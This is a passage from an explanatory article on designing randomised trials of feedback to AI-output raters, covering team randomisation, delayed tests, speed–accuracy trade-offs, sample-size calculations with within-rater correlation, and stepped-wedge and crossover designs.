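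If raters talk to each other, the experimenter should randomise whole teams, since a rater who learns to search for titles may tell a colleague who wasn't given the feedback. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomising by team in trials of whether AI tools help people, which have many of the same problems. It also recommends registering the plan in advance and hiding from graders which group a piece of work came from. Nobody has yet tested whether following its 33 guidelines leads to better studies.

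The same guidelines call for an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by assigned group, even people who ignored the feedback. Raters who quit are harder to include because they stop producing labels. The organiser could pay them to take the final test anyway, and should at least report how many left each group, because feedback that drives away weak raters will raise the group's average score even if nobody learns anything.

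The final test should use items nobody has seen and come some time after the feedback ends, because waiting can change the result. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* describes an experiment in which students learned categories through different types of training, with either correct answers or explanations as feedback. When the researchers tested 180 of them seven days later, neither the type of training nor the type of feedback made a significant difference, although earlier experiments in the series had found differences after shorter delays.

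Gains can also last. In *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes*, 36 people got feedback on judgements that tend to reveal stereotypes about jobs. After this training, their accuracy on new items that contradicted the stereotypes was 6.5% higher, and it was no lower a week later. But this figure compares the same people before and after training, so practice may explain some of the rise.

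Raters' own opinions of whether they have improved can't replace a test. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people who looked for manipulation in AI-written conversations. Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. By the end, they felt more competent and more certain of their answers, and they took 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6. But agreement between them rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the difference was not statistically significant.

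Markiewicz and colleagues also found that AI models trained on the later labels did slightly better than those trained on the earlier ones, which they take as a sign that the later labels were of higher quality. But they tested the models against labels that the same annotators had produced in between, so the later labels may simply have matched habits the group had picked up. The study had no agreed right answers to check against and no comparison group.

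### Variety and time

Accuracy can hold steady while work becomes less varied. Hata and colleagues also studied nine months of records from workers who wrote descriptions of images. Among those who did at least 100 tasks, average accuracy hardly changed (97.9% at the start and 96.6% at the end), but the share of distinct word pairs in their descriptions fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. A few workers came to write sentences that would fit almost any picture. A trial with red-teamers should therefore count the kinds of failure they find as well as their successful attacks.

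Time matters because slower work costs more. Suppose feedback raises accuracy from 80% to 83% but makes each item take 10% longer. A rater who used to label 100 items and get 80 right will now label about 91 in the same time and get about 75 right. That may be a good trade for safety checks, where a wrong label can do harm, but not for a project that mainly needs a large number of labels.

Training takes time too. *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (2024) gives a rule for when it pays off, assuming that training items cost as much as ordinary ones:

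ordinary items / training items > old accuracy / (new accuracy − old accuracy)

In one dataset, workers' average accuracy rose from 55% to 79% after they answered ten training questions and saw the right answers. With that gain, the extra correct answers make up for the work lost to training after 23 ordinary items. If accuracy rises only from 80% to 83%, this takes about 267 items, and the improvement has to last that long.

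### How many raters a trial needs

A rise of 3 points is a realistic target because it is close to the median gain of 2.7 points in the Cochrane trials of feedback to health professionals.

Suppose the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 83%, and a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. If every label were independent, each group would need:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,620 labels

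The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing AI models, can do this kind of calculation.

But labels from one rater aren't independent, because a careful person tends to be right again and again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes a similar adjustment for related questions in tests of AI models. If each rater provides 50 labels and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.05, the organiser must multiply the number of labels by:

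1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

Each group then needs about 9,050 labels, or 181 raters.

Collecting more labels from each rater helps little. With 200 labels each, the trial would still need 144 raters per group, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which people happened to be in which group. A correlation of 0.05 means that raters' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, the correlation is about 0.01 and 78 raters per group are enough. A small pilot to estimate this variation could therefore save a lot of money.

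The size of the effect matters even more. With the original correlation of 0.05, the organiser would need only about 42 raters per group to detect a 6-point rise. Small teams should therefore test big changes, such as a new training course, rather than small changes to an email's wording.

The 2026 guidelines recommend a 0.5% risk of a false alarm, instead of 5%, for new claims about the effects of AI. That would raise the number of raters needed from 181 to about 307. The stricter standard makes sense for a published claim that other developers will rely on, but a team choosing between two kinds of message that are easy to produce can accept more risk.

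Planning the sample size in advance doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized effect in their debate experiments, and they recruited 507. But the 95% confidence interval for judges' accuracy on a question related to the one they had heard debated was 49% to 67%, which is consistent with a large benefit or none at all.

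### Cheaper designs

An organiser who wants everyone to get feedback eventually can introduce it in stages. For example, six teams could start in random order, two each in weeks 3, 5 and 7. In week 4, she can compare the two teams that have feedback with the four that don't. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* explains that this "stepped-wedge" design tends to detect effects more easily than an ordinary trial of whole groups, but is more open to bias because it also compares different points in time.

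That is a serious risk in rating work, where people get better with practice and the AI system changes. In simulated trials of school exercise programmes, *Designing stepped wedge trials to evaluate physical activity interventions in schools* found that seasonal changes in children's activity could make the estimated effect 13% too low or 8% too high. *Reported problems and responses during the conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* describes other problems in real trials, such as staff discussing the new treatment with other groups and participants leaving before researchers could measure the results. Once the last team has started receiving feedback, there is no team without it to compare with, so it is hard to test whether any improvement lasts.

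A team can also use each rater as her own control. Half of the raters get feedback in the first month and none in the second, while the other half do the reverse. This needs fewer people because each person's usual ability cancels out. However, the result will be wrong if the feedback has a lasting effect.

Suppose feedback raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, and raters keep the whole gain after it stops.

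| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback first | 84% | 84% |
| Feedback second | 80% | 84% |
| Apparent effect of feedback | 4 points | 0 points |

Averaging the two months gives an effect of 2 points, half the true figure. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the error is always half the difference between what the two groups carry over from the first month. They also warn against using a statistical test for carryover to decide whether to average the months, because the test often misses carryover.

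Medical researchers sometimes leave a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* describes a trial in which hospitals waited one to two months before switching. A gap would work for raters only if they forgot what they had learned, and the organiser wants them to remember it.

The design is better suited to reminders that are expected to work only while they are on screen, such as a prompt to check every source. If the organiser has already used it for feedback that might teach something, she can still analyse the first month alone as an ordinary randomised trial, though this requires more raters.
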